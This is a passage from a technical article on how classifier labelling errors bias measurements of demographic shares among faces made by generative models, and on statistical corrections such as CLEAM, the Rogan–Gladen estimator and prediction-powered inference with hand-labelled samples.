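The measured shares span 12 points, though the classifiers labelled output from the same generator. A researcher who used VGG-16 to label only the output, and compared the result with a training share of 64.2%, would conclude that a faithful generator under-represented female faces by 11 points.

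ResNet-18 shows the correction at work. It recognised 94.7% of female faces and mistook 1.7% of male faces for female, so the corrected share is

(0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017) = 0.638

Across both attributes and the four main classifiers, the raw errors for StyleGAN2 ranged from 4.98% to 17.13%. These errors are relative to the true share, so 4.98% here means 3.2 percentage points. Teo and colleagues report that their method, Classifier Error-Aware Measurement (CLEAM), reduced the errors to at most 1.25%. The gain for VGG-16 may be smaller than they report, because applying the CLEAM formula to their published numbers gives an estimated share of 62.6%, not 63.6%.

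A classifier with high average accuracy can still mismeasure the share of a smaller group. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, for the face of "an individual", 18.6% of the faces were female. CLIP, with an average accuracy of 98.7%, put the share at 20.3%, a relative overstatement of 9%. Because male faces were so common, mislabelling even a few of them as female noticeably raised the measured female share.

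The point estimate in CLEAM is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. CLEAM also gives a 95% interval, which for ResNet-18 runs from 62.9% to 64.6%. This is too narrow as a statement about StyleGAN2, partly because it treats the classifier's accuracy as known exactly. In fact, the researchers measured it on a tenth of CelebA-HQ at most, or about 3,000 photographs. Allowing for this adds two terms to the variance of the corrected share:

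[*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *p*²*Se*(1 − *Se*)/*n*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*)²*Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*n*<sub>0</sub>] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

where *n* is the number of generated faces, and *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>0</sub> are the numbers of members and outsiders in the set used to measure accuracy. With 1,000 validation photographs of each sex, the standard error would be 0.70 points instead of 0.48. The interval also assumes 12,000 independent faces, but the 30 batches came from about 9,000, so some faces must have appeared more than once.

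For a small group, uncertainty about specificity can outweigh all other uncertainty. Estimating a specificity of 98% from 1,000 non-members alone gives the corrected share of a 4% group a standard error of almost half a percentage point, which generating more faces would not reduce.

Teo and colleagues also used ResNet-18 and the correction to compare both GANs with CelebA-HQ on several attributes, including sex, youth and baldness. Both GANs were less skewed than their training data, with shares closer to an even split. The amplification view predicts the opposite, so this result counts against it, at least for common attributes. The evidence is weaker for rare attributes such as baldness, which only 2.24% of CelebA photographs show. ResNet-18 was 93.0% accurate on one of the two classes for baldness and 97.2% on the other, so it wrongly labelled at least 2.8% of non-bald faces as bald.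 If the assumed error rate were wrong by half a percentage point, the corrected share of bald faces would change by about a quarter, enough to make a GAN look less skewed than it is.

### When errors cancel and when they invent a gap

A representation gap is a difference between two shares, and errors that affect both shares equally largely drop out. Suppose that the labeller has the same sensitivity and specificity on training photographs and generated faces. Subtracting one measured share from the other gives

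measured gap = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) × true gap

For any labeller better than chance, the factor in brackets lies between 0 and 1. Equal error rates therefore shrink a true gap but can't reverse it or create a gap where there is none.

Teo and colleagues also imitated generators with known shares by drawing labelled CelebA photographs in chosen proportions. For the attribute "young", their classifier's accuracies for the two classes were 74.9% and 85.2%, which gives a shrinkage factor of 0.60. As the true share of one class fell from 90% to 50% in steps of ten points, the measured share fell from 69% to 45% in steps of six.

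Labelling errors that shrink the measured gap make real losses harder to detect. With 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, a fall from 4% to 3% appears as a fall from 5.7% to 4.8%. The absolute gap hardly changes, but the apparent relative loss is 16% instead of 25%, because both counts include faces wrongly assigned to the group. Detecting the fall would take about 9,000 images per set instead of 5,300. The smaller gap also makes it too easy to conclude that a generator preserved a group's share, unless the researcher reduces the margin of the equivalence test by the same factor as the gap.

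The cancelling of errors also weakens one of Teo and colleagues' criticisms of earlier work. They note that a well-known method for making generators fairer improved the measured balance by only 2.35%, less than the smallest labelling error they found, 4.98%. But a study that uses one classifier to compare a generator before and after treatment can detect an improvement smaller than the classifier's error, as long as the error stays the same. When Teo and colleagues retested the method, the improvement remained after correction. For black hair, the larger class's share fell from 72.9% to 71.6% in the raw counts and from 80.3% to 78.5% in the corrected figures, so the raw counts had understated the change.

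Unequal error rates are much more dangerous. With subscripts r for real photographs and g for generated faces, the measured gap becomes

(*Se*<sub>r</sub> + *Sp*<sub>r</sub> − 1) × true gap + *p*<sub>g</sub>(*Se*<sub>g</sub> − *Se*<sub>r</sub>) − (1 − *p*<sub>g</sub>)(*Sp*<sub>g</sub> − *Sp*<sub>r</sub>)

For a small group, 1 − *p*<sub>g</sub> is close to 1, so almost the whole difference in specificity goes straight into the gap. In these examples, sensitivity is 95% throughout:

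| True share, real → generated | Specificity, real | Specificity, generated | Measured share, real → generated | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% → 4% | 98% | 98% | 5.72% → 5.72% | None |
| 4% → 3% | 98% | 98% | 5.72% → 4.79% | Loss of 16% |
| 4% → 4% | 98% | 99% | 5.72% → 4.76% | Loss of 17% |
| 4% → 3% | 99% | 98% | 4.76% → 4.79% | Gain of under 1% |

If labelling error rates differ slightly between the training images and the generated ones, a generator that reproduces a group's share faithfully can give almost the same counts as one that lost a quarter of the group but was labelled with equal error rates. If the error rates differ in the opposite direction, they can hide a loss of that size.

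Differences of this size do occur. Teo and colleagues used their hand labels to measure classifier accuracy on the generated faces. Most rates were within about a percentage point of those for real photographs, and correcting the shares with the generated-face rates instead changed them very little. But ResNet-18 mistook 1.7% of male faces for female in real photographs and 3.4% in StyleSwin's output. Because about two-thirds of the faces were female, this increase adds only 0.6 points to the measured female share. The same increase would add 1.6 points to the measured share of a 4% group, enough to hide the loss of more than a third of that group.

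Error rates can differ between real and generated faces because the generated ones are blurrier, more uniform or oddly lit. They can also differ if the classifier trained on the same photographs as the generator, because it will then label those photographs better than any new image, including the generator's. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by representing the real data with CelebA's validation set, which the classifier had not trained on.

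That choice has a drawback, because the generator did not learn from the validation set. The validation set contains about 20,000 photographs of 1,000 celebrities, none of whom appear in the training set. For a trait that stays the same across a person's photographs, such as sex, it is more like a sample of 1,000 than of 20,000. Chance alone could make its male share differ from the training share by a percentage point or two. Training a classifier on half of the training photographs and using it to label the other half, then swapping the halves and repeating, would avoid both problems, as long as no celebrity appeared in both halves.

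Researchers can also try to make the classifier's error rates on real and generated faces more alike. Maluleke and colleagues trained their race classifier on FairFace photographs and on faces from three extra generators, one trained only on Black faces, one only on white faces and one only on faces of other races, so the group of each generated face was already fairly certain. With text-to-image models, an auditor can request faces from a stated group and check the labels, as Wei and colleagues did. An ordinary face GAN can't be prompted for a group, so people have to look at the faces to check the labels.

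### Faces near the decision boundary

Some attributes are much more sensitive to small changes in error rates than others. A classifier usually gives each face a score and assigns the label if the score passes a fixed boundary. If generated faces score slightly higher or lower than real ones, only faces near the boundary change label. Zhang and colleagues showed that when every score rises by δ, the measured share changes by

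∫<sub>*b*−δ</sub><sup>*b*</sup> *f*(*x*) d*x* ≈ δ × *f*(*b*)

where *b* is the boundary and *f* is the density of scores. Suppose that all scores rise by half a unit. If the density at the boundary is 0.01 per unit, the share rises by half a point. If it is 0.08, the share rises by four points.

The researchers sorted CelebA's attributes by this density, using 0.01 as the threshold. The attributes they call *non-spectrum-based*, such as "male", eyeglasses and hats, are mostly clear-cut, and few faces fall near the boundary. Many faces fall near it for *spectrum-based* attributes, such as "young", "smiling" and "big nose". The researchers then generated 10,000 faces with a large diffusion model and labelled the real and generated faces with the same classifier. The measured shares differed between the real and generated faces by an average of 0.71 points for non-spectrum-based attributes and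 3.25 points for spectrum-based ones. BigGAN's shifts were larger for both kinds.

A second classifier with a different design gave similar shifts, but with it three attributes, including blond hair, moved into the graded group. An attribute's sensitivity therefore depends on the classifier as well as the faces.

These results are good evidence that many measured shifts come from small changes in numerous borderline faces rather than the disappearance of a distinct group. Zhang and colleagues found that the score distributions for real and generated faces were generally close, which would be unlikely if a well-separated group had lost much of its share. But the results don't show whether the small changes were real. Generated faces might look a little older, or their smoother texture might mislead the classifier. BigGAN's images looked more washed out than the large diffusion model's, so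 some of its extra shift could come from labelling errors.

The low average for clear-cut attributes also does not rule out large relative errors for small groups. Ten of the 14 attributes in this category, including baldness, moustaches and pale skin, appear in fewer than 7% of CelebA photographs. For a group with a 4.3% share, a shift of 0.71 percentage points would be about a sixth of that share. Rare attributes tend to have few faces near the boundary because few faces have those attributes. The relevant measure for a small group is the density of faces at the boundary relative to the group's share, and Zhang and colleagues did not sort attributes by that measure.

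Age shows how the two measures can disagree. Suppose that the apparent ages of the training faces follow a normal distribution with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 15, and that the generator makes everyone look one year younger:

| Age group | Training share | Generated share | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 35 | 50.0% | 47.3% | 2.7 points | 5% |
| Over 60 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 0.6 points | 13% |

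If generated faces are labelled one year too young, the measured share of people over 60 falls by an eighth, although the generator has not dropped anyone. Smoother skin could easily cause an error of that size. Such a small error does not explain every reported loss of older faces. The fall from 4.03% to 0.57% in one set of DiscoFaceGAN's faces would require a shift of more than ten years in this example.

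A generator can produce fewer faces that look over 60 because it drops older people or because it makes everyone look slightly younger. Counting those faces can't distinguish the two, but comparing the whole distribution of apparent ages can help. Dropping older people would leave the mix of ages among everyone else unchanged, while making everyone look younger would shift the whole distribution.

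Skin tone raises the same problem, since a slight increase in image brightness can move many faces across a boundary between "light" and "dark". Repeating the comparison with several boundaries shows whether a gap depends on where the boundary is set. The classifier's density test can also be misleading here, because a classifier can sort faces sharply by a trait that viewers disagree about. The test put pale skin among the clear-cut attributes, but two people who labelled 1,000 CelebA photographs in an earlier study agreed about pale skin less than 85% of the time.

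### Correcting the count with a hand-labelled sample

Researchers rarely have the budget to label every face by hand, but they can label a random sample and use it to correct the software's count. Suppose that software labels 50,000 generated faces and places 5.72% of them in a group. People then label 2,000 of these faces, chosen at random, and place 80 in the group where the software placed 114. The software overcounted by 34 faces in 2,000, or 1.7 points, so the corrected share is 4.02%. In symbols, with *c* the software's label and *h* the human label (1 for members and 0 for everyone else), the estimate is

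average of *c* over all faces + average of (*h* − *c*) over the hand-labelled faces

This needs no assumption about sensitivity or specificity, because we can measure their combined effect on those images directly from the sample. Doing the same with a separate random sample of the training photographs removes the danger of unequal error rates, which classifier accuracy from another dataset can't do.

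Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general version of this approach in 2023 under the name *prediction-powered inference*. It gives valid confidence intervals however poor the software is, since a bad classifier only makes the correction larger and noisier. The variance is roughly

Var(*c*)/*N* + Var(*h* − *c*)/*n*

for *N* software labels and *n* hand labels. When *N* is large, the second term dominates, and it is small if people and software rarely disagree. In the example, the standard error is 0.34 points, against 0.44 points for the 2,000 hand labels alone.

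A refinement multiplies the software's labels by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the hand labels, and at λ = 1 it is the plain correction. The best weight for the example is about 0.64, because a third of the faces that the software places in the group don't belong there. The savings can be large. The following table gives the approximate number of hand labels needed in each set to detect a fall from 4% to 3% with 80% power, if software with 95% sensitivity also labels 50,000 images in each set:

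| Software's specificity | Hand labels alone | Plain correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 5,300 | 3,800 | 2,300 |
| 99% | 5,300 | 2,000 | 1,600 |

Improving the software from 98% to 99% specificity therefore saves hundreds of hand labels even after the correction has removed its bias.

The hand-labelled sample must be random. If people label only faces that the software places in the group, they will find its false additions but none of the members it missed. The researcher can label a larger fraction of those faces than of the rest if the results are weighted to correct for the difference. But missed members are so rare among the remaining faces (about one in 470 in the example) that a sample of a few hundred might contain one or none, and the estimate would depend heavily on which.

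Calibrating a classifier's probabilities is not a substitute for correcting the measured share for labelling errors. Many classifiers report probabilities that are too high or too low, and standard *calibration* methods fix this. Teo and colleagues tried three such methods on a classifier for perceived attractiveness. The average error in the measured share was 12.4% without calibration, between 10.1% and 14.5% with it, and 2.0% with their own correction. Temperature scaling, the method that corrected the probabilities best, left the error at 12.4% because it never changes which label a face receives.

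Hand labels correct the software's count to match what people would have counted, so they can't remove people's own errors. If viewers tend to call blurry faces white, the corrected share will reflect that tendency. Labellers' expectations about generated faces would not influence the labels if the training and generated images were mixed in one task, reduced to the same resolution and not identified as real or generated. This would not help with faces that the generator itself has blurred.

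Unidentifiable faces can also distort a group's measured share. Teo and colleagues discarded about 3% of the GAN faces as unidentifiable, and noticed that their classifiers assigned these faces to either class roughly at random. This hardly affects the result for sex, where both classes are common. But if software placed half of these faces in a 4% group, it would add 1.5 points to that group's measured share.
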